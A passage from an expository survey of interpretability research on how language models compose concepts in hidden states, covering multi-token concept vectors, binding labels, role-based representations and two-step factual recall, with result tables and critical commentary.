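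A plain sum of token vectors would be a poor way to represent a longer expression. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that it gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. They instead let the model read the expression and then look at what remains of it in later text. Their prompt asks the model to remember a concept and continues with an unrelated fact, that the capital of France is Paris. They average the hidden states over selected words of that fact, after subtracting what these states contain on average for other concepts:

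v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t − μ_t),

where h_t is the state at word t, μ_t is the average state there, and the weights α_t add up to 1.

To check these vectors, the researchers split 500 single-token words in two, such as *airport* into *air* and *port*, and compared each v_C with reference directions for all 500 intact words. In five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, v_C was closest to the correct word's direction for 98.0 to 99.8% of the words. The average of the two pieces' own directions was closest to the correct word for only 23.4 to 66.8%, and in Gemma-3-12B it did worse than the first piece alone. A model's vector for a word evidently contains much that the vectors for its pieces don't, as one would expect with pieces like *n* and *ort*.

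### Can a state without a token produce the word?

The experiment with the repetition prompt partly answers this question. Llama 2 7B could write a word of several tokens from a single vector that had no entry in the vocabulary. But the prompt was an instruction to repeat the input, and the vector entered at the bottom of the network, so every layer could process it.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried adding such words to the model's vocabulary. For each split word, they took the hidden state from the earliest layer at which the model could repeat the word. To turn this state into an embedding and an unembedding, they fitted rotations that map the hidden states of existing single-token words onto those words' embeddings and unembeddings, then applied them to the new word's state. Finally, they trained two correction matrices, shared by all new words, and kept the rest of the model frozen.

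The researchers added many words to Llama 2 7B in this way and compared these entries with ones made by averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces. The table shows the percentage of the model's top predictions that were correct.

| Text | New words, averaged pieces | New words, hidden states | All tokens, original model | All tokens, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1 | 17.1 | 52.2 | 51.9 |
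| Medical abstracts | 12.3 | 18.0 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7 | 40.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |

Entries made from hidden states worked better in all three cases. In Arabic, the model predicted the whole word in one step about as often as the original model predicted just its first piece (41.3%). In English, it fell well short of the original's 32.2%. It sometimes predicted the old first piece instead, and counting those predictions as correct too raises its accuracy to 28.4%.

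The method requires some training, because the correction matrices are learned. But these matrices are the same for every new word, so the information about which word to write must come from the hidden state. In the toy example, the model could already form the vector (1, −1) and only needed a row in the unembedding table to output *queen*. However, researchers have to know the word beforehand, and Kaplan and colleagues left out words that the model could not repeat from any layer.

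#### Exchanging one phrase for another

A composed vector could also affect the output without ever appearing as a word. Gong and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of two concepts, neither of which the prompts name. To illustrate with capitals, one prompt might describe New Zealand and the other South Korea. The researchers took the state from the first prompt, removed its component along the vector for *New Zealand*, and added the vector for *South Korea*:

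x′ = x − (component along New Zealand) + (South Korea).

If the vectors represent the concepts, the answer should move from *Wellington* to *Seoul*. The operation has the same form as b − a + c, except that x comes from a model partway through answering a question. The researchers set the strength of the addition using a normal run on the second prompt.

They ran 2,400 such trials per model. The concepts ranged from single words split into more than one token, such as *blackmail*, to four-word phrases. In a clean swap, the other prompt's answer entered the ten most probable tokens and the original answer left them. The figures are percentages of trials.

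| Model | New answer in top ten | Old answer still in top ten | Clean swap | Clean swap, addition only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 17.2 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.0 | 11.8 | 44.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 16.2 | 41.9 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.6 | 31.8 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.2 | 3.8 | 59.0 | 54.9 |

Adding random vectors of the same size produced clean swaps in at most 1.6% of trials, and removing the old concept without adding a new one did so in at most 1.7%. The result therefore depends on which concept the researchers add. Subtracting the old concept also helps, raising the rate of clean swaps by 4 to 17 percentage points.

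This is good evidence that a vector for a phrase can steer a model's output even though no token stands for the phrase, but weaker evidence about how it does so. A vector that the model forms while reading *South Korea* may already make *Seoul* more likely directly, so the model would not have to look up the capital after the swap. The criterion is also lenient, since the answer only has to be among the top ten tokens, and in Qwen3.6-27B the swap mostly failed to achieve even that.

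#### The J-lens and its extensions

The swaps build on work that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026. Their J-lens differs from the logit lens in that it estimates how a hidden state affects the final state. The J stands for the Jacobian, the same kind of table of slopes that Hernandez and colleagues used for relations, but here averaged over many texts and over later positions. Apart from normalisation, the score of a token w for a hidden state h is

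u_w · (J h),

where J is the average Jacobian. As Gong and colleagues report, Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-scoring tokens as those that the model is poised to put into words.

This formula contains the unembedding u_w, so a phrase without an unembedding has no score. Gurnee and colleagues proposed two methods for handling such phrases. The Template Lens prepares vectors for a fixed list of phrases, and the Oracle Lens trains additional models to propose phrases for a hidden state and to turn phrases back into vectors. Gong and colleagues wanted a method that needs less computation. They estimate that preparing the Oracle Lens for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Preparing their own method takes about 0.1 hours for 52 layers, provided the J-lens already exists.

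Their method, the Concept Lens, is unrelated to the concept lens that turned Athens − Greece + China into *Beijing*. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens as possible first pieces and has the model complete each into a phrase, with the original prompt as context. It then computes v_C for every phrase and ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the hidden state. Vectors from the Template Lens did much worse in the swaps, which were clean in 1.4 to 9.8% of trials. So if one vector for a phrase fails, the model may still have the concept, since another vector for the same phrase may work.

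### Two ways to fail

When a composed vector does not produce the expected word, the model may not have formed the concept, or it may have formed one that no single token expresses. The top token can be the same in both cases. In the toy example, the model outputs *woman* if the sum is (1, −1) and *queen* is missing from the vocabulary. It also outputs *woman* if the state is (0, −1), which has no royalty component.

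Some splits clearly belong to the first kind. In Busigin and Pinter's example, splitting *advanced* into *ad* and *vanced* leads Llama 2 7B to predict continuations such as *technology*, much as the intact word does. Splitting it into *advance* and *d* leads the model to predict *raft* and *iet*, as if the final *d* were starting a new word like *draft* or *diet*. More generally, the model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

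A linear probe can already detect this failure after layer 2. In isolated words, it distinguished the best fifth of splits from the worst fifth with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random successful split above a random failed one 94% of the time. For words in ordinary sentences, the AUROC was 0.97. A researcher could therefore check whether the model has assembled a word before adding a relation vector to it, though so far only for words that also exist as single tokens.

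The *black hole* example looks more like a failure to name the concept. The prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is *event horizon*. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks *black* eighth, but that token could also be part of *black coffee*. The Concept Lens ranks *black hole* first. Overall, when it started from the J-lens, the Concept Lens placed the intended phrase in its top ten at some layer for 36.6% of prompts. This rose to 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers.

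Most misses occurred because the method never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. This standard is generous, since the phrase only had to reach the top ten at one of dozens of layers, but random rankings met it less than 0.4% of the time. So the states often contain evidence of a phrase even when a search starting from single tokens fails to find it.

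Other failures are hard to assign to either kind. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon, but the repetition prompt might also fail to extract a word that the state does represent. Gong and colleagues reworded their prompts to end with a request for only the answer. The J-lens version of their method then placed the right phrase in the top ten for 43 to 56% of prompts in Gemma-3-12B but for at most 4.2% in Qwen3-14B. They think Qwen may not consistently form the concept under these prompts. But the first piece of the phrase also rarely appeared in the J-lens, so the method would have had little to start from even if Qwen had formed the concept.

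The capitalisation test has the same ambiguity, because Merullo and colleagues measured only the tokens. The vector may have produced a state for *Purple* that the shared piece *Pur* represents poorly, or it may not have produced such a state. One could find out by computing v_C for *Purple* and checking whether the state moves towards it, or by inserting the state into the repetition prompt.

### Concepts for which there is no word

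Most of these experiments require a name for the concept. Kaplan and colleagues need a string that the model can repeat, and Busigin and Pinter need a single token for comparison. The verbalised analogy vectors of Blasi Núñez and colleagues came with whole descriptions, but every target was an existing word. None of these experiments shows whether a model can compose a concept that has no name.

The closest evidence concerns concepts that English expresses only in a phrase. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B two versions of a puzzle about who is youngest, one consistent and one contradictory. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" both times. At layer 17, the top phrase was *youngest person* for the consistent version and *contradiction between the statements* for the contradictory one. In another pair, the same remark was sarcastic in one conversation and sincere in the other. The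 phrase *humour or irony* ranked 3rd for the sarcastic remark and 4,930th for the sincere one.

These states apparently differ in ways that a single token would describe poorly. But there are only a few examples, and the model proposed the phrases after reading the same prompts. The ranking shows only that *contradiction between the statements* matched the state better than the other phrases. It doesn't show that the model has one vector for this concept, let alone that it made that vector by adding those of simpler concepts.

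The bereaved parent would make a cleaner test because the arithmetic predicts a particular vector. Researchers could compute orphan − child + parent from hidden states and compare it with v_C for "a parent whose child has died". They would need to show that the sum is closer to this phrase than to *orphan*, *parent* or "a parent who has died", which all share part of the phrase's meaning. They could then add the sum to a prompt to see whether it changes what the model writes. The phrase is longer than the two to four tokens that Gong and colleagues tested, so v_C might be unreliable.

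## Can a sum record which concept belongs to which?

"A parent whose child has died" and "a child whose parent has died" contain the same concepts, so adding one vector each for *parent*, *child* and *dead* gives the same result for both. A sum records which concepts are present but not how they relate to each other. Coloured shapes make a simple example. Let

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1).

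A red square and a blue circle sum to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do a red circle and a blue square. No later layer, even a non-linear one, can distinguish the two scenes from this vector alone, because its input is the same in both cases. Researchers call this the binding problem. Addition loses word order in the same way, since dog + bites + man equals man + bites + dog.

Language models can usually answer questions about such sentences, so they must do something other than add one fixed vector per concept. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas survey possible alternatives and ask how each would affect the search for features, the directions that stand for concepts. Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, which learns many directions so that each hidden state is approximately a sum of a few of them.

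### Ways to keep concepts apart

A transformer can keep the two objects at separate token positions. The state at *square* could then be red + square = (1, 0, 1, 0) and the state at *circle* blue + circle = (0, 1, 0, 1). No single state describes the whole scene, so the model must find the right position whenever it needs one of the objects. It could use a pointer, which is a vector that marks a position in the text, or give two related words the same label. A researcher who examines one state at a time would find all the concepts but miss the relation between them. Labels are especially easy to miss because they only need to differ from one another. They could be practically random from text to text, and a sparse autoencoder might find no recurring direction to learn.

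Another option is to transform each vector according to its role before adding it:

r = A x + B y,

where A is a matrix for the one who acts and B a matrix for the one acted upon. Let *dog* be (1, 0) and *man* (0, 1), and let A write to the first two of four numbers and B to the last two. Then "dog bites man" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" is (0, 1, 1, 0), leaving out the verb. But the state now needs two directions for every concept. If they have to share a limited space, they overlap, and reading them becomes less accurate as the number of roles grows.

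A sparse autoencoder applied to such states would probably find *dog* twice, once as Adog and once as Bdog, with nothing to indicate that they are the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Echo features could mislead attempts to control a model. Suppose that a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's state to the current one, and that v is the direction for toxic content. A probe trained on the state at a harmless last word would learn to detect toxicity from Av, the trace of the previous word. Subtracting Av would not remove v from states where the current word is toxic. The best vector for predicting toxic text may therefore be a poor one for preventing it. This example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies in which the best vectors for prediction and control differed.

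Finally, a model can give every combination its own direction. With one number each for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, the two scenes become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). But a thousand concepts form a million ordered pairs. The outer product xyᵀ, a table of every number in x multiplied by every number in y, produces these directions systematically. Multiplying the table for a red square by the vector for *square* gives back *red*. If x and y have n numbers each, however, the table has n², so a model has to compress it to fit a hidden state.

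A search for features would then find many narrow concepts instead of the general one we might expect. In one small language model, a sparse autoencoder found separate features for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions. The search may miss rare combinations because they don't occur often enough. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden features "dark matter".

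### Labels added to words

Labels turn out to be more than a theoretical possibility. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested for them mainly in LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to say which city Bob lives in, which also requires getting from *Thailand* to *Bangkok*. Their hypothesis is that the state at country a in pair k is

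f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) depends only on the country and b(k), the binding vector, only on the pair. The names have binding vectors too, and the model answers by finding the country whose label matches that of the name.

The researchers averaged the second country's state over 500 samples and subtracted the first country's average state to get the step from the first label to the second. They then added this step to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. If the hypothesis is right, this should swap the labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model still preferred the answer that fits the text.

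| Question about | No change | Countries' labels exchanged | Names' labels exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 99 | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| Second person | 100 | 3 | 1 | 99 |

A model guessing between the two cities would score about 50%, so a score near zero means it consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of labels made them match again and restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, with scores of 97% or higher.

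This is addition in the sense of word2vec, because the same step works for any country. It is also much more reliable than the capitals vector that Merullo and colleagues transplanted, although the test only compares two possible answers. But the added vector is a label and contains no information about France or Thailand.

The labels do not seem to be just positions in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information of the two names until they had traded places, the answers barely changed. The labels also work across tasks. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 33%, the researchers erased the labels and added new ones. Labels from the same task gave 88% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random vectors gave 31%. Exchanging labels worked better in larger models. It did not work for one question-answering task, which relied on a different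 mechanism in which the model appears to bind the attribute directly to the entity.

Labels solve the binding problem only if the words stay at separate positions. With labels p and q added to the coloured shapes, a red square and a blue circle give

(red + p) + (square + p) + (blue + q) + (circle + q) = (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2p + 2q.

Adding the concept vectors for "a red circle and a blue square" gives the same total as adding those for "a blue circle and a red square", so the sum doesn't record which color belongs to which shape. The model needs attention to compare the labels before it combines the words.

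### Longer lists and newer models

Feng and Steinhardt used texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, went up to 20 groups of entities and tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know what the state at the end of the question contains just before the model retrieves the answer. Consider these two prompts:

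- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers moved the final state from the second prompt into the first. If that state means "the item in the second group", the model should now answer *jam*. If it means "whatever belongs to Ann", the model should answer *ale*. If it points directly to the word *pie*, the model should answer *pie*.

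The models used all three kinds of information. At the beginning and end of a long list, the position of the group almost completely determined the answer. In the middle, position predicted the exact answer only about 20% of the time, with many of the errors landing on neighbouring groups, and the models relied more on the other two kinds. Models need the direct pointer for questions such as "Who loves tea?" because attention can't draw on later words. The state at *Tim* cannot contain *tea*, which comes later, so the model can't find *Tim* by searching for a name labelled with *tea*.

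A further test distinguished the pointer from the answer. When the moved state pointed to *cod*, a word absent from the first prompt, Gemma 2 2B did not answer *cod*. It did when the state came from one layer later. So at the earlier layer, the state contained only a reference to the word, which the model could not resolve.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then predicted the model's choice among the 20 items by adding three scores for each item. One score peaks at the correct position and falls off gradually around it, and the other two are bonuses for the items that the other two signals point to. The predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, where 1 means identical. A prediction based only on the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 from giving every item the same probability. Using only the gradual position score gave between 0.69 and 0.84, so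 the result for exact position understates how much position matters. The sum is a simplification, because the signals strengthen or weaken each other when they point to nearby groups.

These results show that numbered labels have limits. Feng and Steinhardt had already found that LLaMA-13b confuses labels that lie close together, and a list of 20 may need more distinct labels than the model can keep apart.

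*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to texts that give each entity several attributes through different relations. It describes a grid in a space of about two to five dimensions, with one cell for each combination of an entity's number and a relation's number. When the researchers moved a state within this space, the predicted attribute changed as the state crossed from one cell into another.

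### Who did what, in a single state

Some states do seem to summarise a whole sentence, for example the state at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tried to reconstruct such states for sentences like "the actor will see the chef." They used a tensor product representation, a 1990 proposal by Paul Smolensky that takes the outer product of each word's vector with a vector for its role and adds the results. After a linear map to the size of the hidden state, this comes to the same thing as a separate matrix for each role:

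x ≈ A_subject s + A_verb v + A_object o + b.

They fitted these vectors and matrices to the states of three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in each. It explained more than 90% in three embedding models, which produce one vector for an entire text and are trained specifically to make that vector useful.

The formula also explains how parallelogram arithmetic can work on sentences. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* as the subject always adds A_subject(linguist − actor), whatever the verb and object, while replacing it as the object adds a different vector, A_object(linguist − actor). Concepts therefore still add up, but each has one vector per role. Zhang and McCoy computed these difference vectors from the fitted formula and used them in analogies between sentences. The computed vectors worked at least as well as those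 taken from real states, even though the test did not exclude the input sentences as answers.

Patching tested whether the models use this structure. In the prompts, an actor or a linguist sees a student, and the model has to say who the student will be seen by. Patching in states built with the fitted steps changed the answer almost exactly as much as patching in states from a real run, at every layer and position.

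This is good evidence that one state can record who did what, but only for very uniform sentences. They all followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and the researchers supplied the roles. A simpler model that learned an unrelated vector for "*actor* as subject" and another for "*actor* as object" could fit the same sentences. Testing the formula on combinations missing from its training data can distinguish the two. Zhang and McCoy report that the formula works for such combinations, in a test they call exploratory.

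#### Is GPT-2 a vector symbolic architecture?

Tensor products belong to a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, which represent structured information with long vectors. These methods group items by adding their vectors (bundling) and record an item's role by transforming its vector (binding), for instance with a matrix. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) argues that GPT-2 small works in a similar way. It proposes that attention unbinds information at earlier positions, bundles the relevant parts and binds the result before adding it to the residual stream, and that neurons in the feed-forward networks then detect particular bundles.

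Their main evidence comes from the weights. GPT-2's word embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another, as bundling requires. The researchers also tried to match each neuron's input weights with a plain sum of word embeddings or attention outputs. In the first layer, the cosine similarity reached 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons. One neuron's weights matched the sum of *remarked*, *commented*, *complained*, *said* and similar words, with a similarity of 0.63. In the middle layers, sums that also included the outputs of earlier FFNs reached 0.3 for 30 to 50% of neurons.

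These similarities are less impressive than they look, because the procedure picks the best matches from many candidates. By a rough estimate, the sum of the 40 best matches among 50,257 random vectors with 768 numbers each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with any target. Real embeddings aren't random, so this isn't an exact benchmark, but it means that the words in a sum are better evidence than its similarity to the target. A list of verbs for speaking, for example, is unlikely to be a coincidence. In one case, Knittel and colleagues also switched off a neuron that appeared to promote *to* after certain words. The score of *to* fell after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

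The evidence for bundling is therefore stronger than the evidence for binding. Near-perpendicular vectors are normal in high dimensions. The researchers also count multiplication by any suitable matrix as binding, but every transformer multiplies states by matrices, so this alone doesn't show that GPT-2 keeps a red square apart from a blue one. Wattenberg and Viégas also point out that attention is not quite role-matrix binding, because each head can write to only a small part of the space and nothing guarantees that different heads keep their outputs separate.

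### How well do the parts predict a phrase?

Plain addition can represent a single phrase surprisingly accurately. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compared sums of word vectors with phrase vectors from commercial embedding models. In Google's and Mistral's models, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was, and closer than the vector for "ball is red-colored". But "red ball" has only one colour and one object, so these results don't show that a sum would record which colour belongs to which object when a red ball is next to a blue cube.

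Addition should also fail for idioms, because the meaning of "black box" has little to do with colour. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜺-compositionality*, replaced a word with a synonym, for example *black* with *dark*, and compared the distance d between the vectors with and without the rest of the sentence:

ε = d(… dark box, … black box) / d(dark, black) − 1.

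If a phrase's meaning comes from its parts, the sentence should bring the two vectors closer, and ε should be low. In an idiom, swapping in the synonym destroys the meaning, so ε should be higher. Across 275 two-word compounds, most of the embedding models distinguished idioms from ordinary phrases this way, some much better than others. Their vectors for "black box" evidently contain something that the vectors for *black* and *box* don't supply.

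Embedding models have to produce one vector per text, but models that predict the next token do not. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) tested whether next-token models can continue from a combined vector. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of a word's tokens, or of a phrase's words, with a single vector and let the model finish. In one task, the model had to name a word from its definition. The table shows the percentage of previously correct answers that each model got wrong when the researchers combined each word's tokens a quarter of the way through the network.

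| Model | Mean of the pieces | Sum of the pieces | Last piece only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 4.9 | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen 3B | 8.6 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 16.2 | 19.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9 | 5.7 | 94.6 |

A sum therefore preserves most of what these models need from a split word. The last column is surprising because Kaplan and colleagues found that the state at a word's last piece is often enough for Llama 2 7B to write out the whole word. Later layers may still need the other pieces for something else.

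Combining whole phrases sharply reduced accuracy when the task was to give a synonym or a more general term. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models build the meaning of a phrase across many layers rather than at any particular one. In a control with models fine-tuned for the definition task, grouping tokens at random reduced accuracy more than grouping them by word, which suggests that linguistic units matter. Llama 3 3B averaged 39% accuracy with random groups and 69% with words across four ways of combining the states.

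However, the study does not measure how closely a sum matches the model's own state for a phrase. Combining the words also removes the separate positions that later attention would read from, along with any labels that show which word belongs to which. A model could therefore fail this test even if one of its states represented the phrase well.

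## When an answer takes two steps, does the model represent the step between?

Some questions require two facts. A person asked when a film's director was born would first recall the director and then the year. A language model may do the same, in which case one of its hidden states should represent the director. It may instead go directly from the film to the year.

Vector arithmetic would make the direct route easy. Suppose that adding v turns any film into its director, and adding w turns any person into a birth year. For a film x,

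(x + v) + w = x + (v + w),

so the single vector v + w gives the same result, and no state has to represent the director. Two linear maps also combine into one. A model needs the middle term only if one of the steps is non-linear, for example if it has to look up a separate fact for each director.

### Knowing both steps but not the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), such as these four:

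| Input x | Middle term f(x) | Answer g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
| Mount Rainier National Park | United States | Washington, D.C. |
| 699 | 709 | 1418 |

Each prompt contained ten solved examples that showed only the input and the answer, so the model had to infer the task. The researchers left out wording such as "the birth year of the director of" because it might lead the model to work in two steps.

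Researchers first measured how often models get a two-step question wrong when they can answer each step correctly on its own. Ofir Press and colleagues named this failure rate the compositionality gap in 2022. For example, if a model knows who directed each of 100 films and when each director was born, but gives the correct birth year for only 40 of them when asked about the director by film title, the gap is 60%.

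In Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used four tasks with 100 questions each. In Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, but it did not shrink further above 70 billion. In OLMo 2, it fell from 74% at one billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

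Part of the gap probably arises because models have difficulty recognising the task. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. But models also struggle with two-step questions when the prompt contains the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question about one of the people. The study pretrained models with up to eight billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of text, and none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

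### Looking for the middle term

For one-step tasks such as naming a country's capital, Merullo and colleagues found that the logit lens often shows the argument (the country) before the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick studied two-step tasks and looked for the result of the first step between the argument and the answer. They used only questions for which Llama 3 3B got the full answer and every step right, and they dropped six tasks that had fewer than ten such questions.

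At each layer, they recorded the middle term's best reciprocal rank (1 divided by its rank) at any token of the question. A question's score is the highest of these values across all layers. In some tasks the steps can come in either order. For example, the model could find the opposite of *bogus* and then translate it into Spanish, or translate *bogus* first and then find the opposite. In those tasks, either middle term counts.

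When the task is to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym clearly appears before the Spanish word. But the director never becomes visible before the year when the task is to give the birth year of a film's director. Even tasks with the same structure can differ, since adding 10 to a number and then doubling it gave a different pattern from adding 100 and then doubling. The score was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none). Models can evidently answer correctly whether or not the middle term appears.

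The scores of individual questions also fell into two groups, with 82% either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model works in two ways, a compositional one that computes the middle term and a direct one that doesn't.

The split is less striking in terms of ranks. A score of at least 0.5 means that the middle term ranked first or second at some layer, and a score below 0.1 means that it never reached the top ten. Only ranks 3 to 10 lie between these groups, in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Middle terms that peaked at 11th and at 50,000th place therefore both count as very low, and the scores would look divided even if the ranks varied smoothly.

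The method also represents each term by its first token, so to detect Martin Scorsese it has to find *Martin*. The experiments on phrases such as *black hole* suggested that a state can represent something even when its first token ranks low. Antonyms are mostly short, common words, while directors' names have several parts, so directors may be harder to detect than antonyms even if the model represents them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar patterns with another way of reading hidden states, but that method also scores only single tokens.

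### Does good vector arithmetic replace the middle term?

To explain why the middle term appears in some tasks and not in others, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested how well one fixed vector b could lead straight from the input to the answer:

e(x) + b ≈ u(g(f(x))).

Here e(x) is the average of the input embeddings of x's tokens, and u is the unembedding of the answer's first token. They fitted b to 100 examples of each task and measured the cosine similarity between the two sides on the rest. This is the word2vec method with a step averaged over many pairs, except that the step goes from input embeddings to unembeddings.

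Across the 12 remaining tasks in Llama 3 3B, the middle term appeared less the better a task fitted such a step (r² = 0.65). The model therefore tended to skip the intermediate concept on tasks where vector arithmetic worked well. The sum v + w at the start of this section shows how that could happen.

The antonym tasks fit this explanation well. Suppose b took *hot* to *frío* (cold) and *cold* to *caliente* (hot), and w took every English word to its Spanish equivalent. Then b − w would turn *hot* into *cold* and *cold* into *hot*, which no fixed vector can do. One vector therefore can't perform both steps, so the model has to find the opposite in some other way.

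The relation held in all five models the researchers tested. They also tried linear maps, which use a matrix instead of the fixed vector. The table shows how well (r²) the fit of each kind of map predicts the middle term's visibility.

| Model | Fixed vector | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
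| OLMo 2 13B | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The averages are 0.66 for fixed vectors and 0.53 for linear maps, but this difference doesn't show that fixed vectors describe the tasks better. A linear map between states with thousands of numbers is a matrix with millions of entries. If the researchers fitted the matrix to the same 100 examples, they could not determine most of its entries.

A more serious problem is that a good fit may have little to do with x. The vector b that minimises the squared error is the average answer minus the average input, so the prediction for a new x is

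mean(u) + (e(x) − mean(e)).

The first part is the same for every question, so if the answers lie close together, it can fit them all well by equaling their average, even if e(x) contributes nothing. For instance, if the answers were (10, 1) and (10, −1), their average, (10, 0), would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both.

Birth years are probably like this. Llama 3 divides numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is *194*, which gives only the decade. A dozen or so such tokens cover the birth years of most film directors, while Spanish adjectives vary far more.

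Another of Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggests the same thing. When they fitted fixed vectors to the separate steps, the fit of the second step predicted the middle term's visibility fairly well (r² = 0.51), but the fit of the first did not (r² = 0.02). Only the second step ends in the same answers as the whole task. They do not compare their vectors with a constant prediction, which would show how much of the correlation depends on the answers alone.

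Closely grouped answers could still make it easier for the model to reach the answer directly. For example, a film's release date narrows down the decade in which its director was born. So the correlation may reflect a real difference in how Llama 3 handles these tasks without showing that the model adds b. The correlation is also based on only 12 tasks, three of which combine antonyms with translation.

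When Khandelwal and Pavlick used their other reading method, r² fell to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may be better at detecting the middle terms.

### Exchanging the middle term

If a model uses the middle term, replacing it should change the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by moving states between tasks that share their first step. In one example, the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of *bogus* in one prompt and the German for the opposite of *philosophical* (*praktisch*, "practical") in another. They took the German prompt's state in which the middle term was most visible and put it into the Spanish prompt.

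If the state contains *practical*, the model should now answer *práctico*. The average score of such answers rose by 0.20, presumably in reciprocal rank, while that of the original answers fell by 0.95. The score of the German answers also rose, by 0.24, so along with the middle term, the state carried either the finished answer or the instruction to write German. The effects were smaller for tasks that start from a product and its company. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly carried over the finished result. The causal evidence for a middle term is therefore clearest for antonyms, where its signature was also clear.

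#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for its FFNs that consists of 30 million features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and many stand for a recognisable concept. For a particular prompt, they computed how the active features affect one another and grouped related ones by hand. The resulting attribution graph shows possible routes from the prompt to the answer. The graph describes the substitute, so they tested it by changing the features in the original model.

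For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word *capital* activates other features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these features lead the model to answer *Austin*. The graph of connections between features also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so a model can use both a direct and a two-step route on the same question.

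When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered *Sacramento*. Replacing Texas with a place that is not an American state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

The last step resembles the additive account of factual recall in *Summing Up the Facts*, but here the subject is Texas, which the prompt never mentions.

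#### Opposites in three languages

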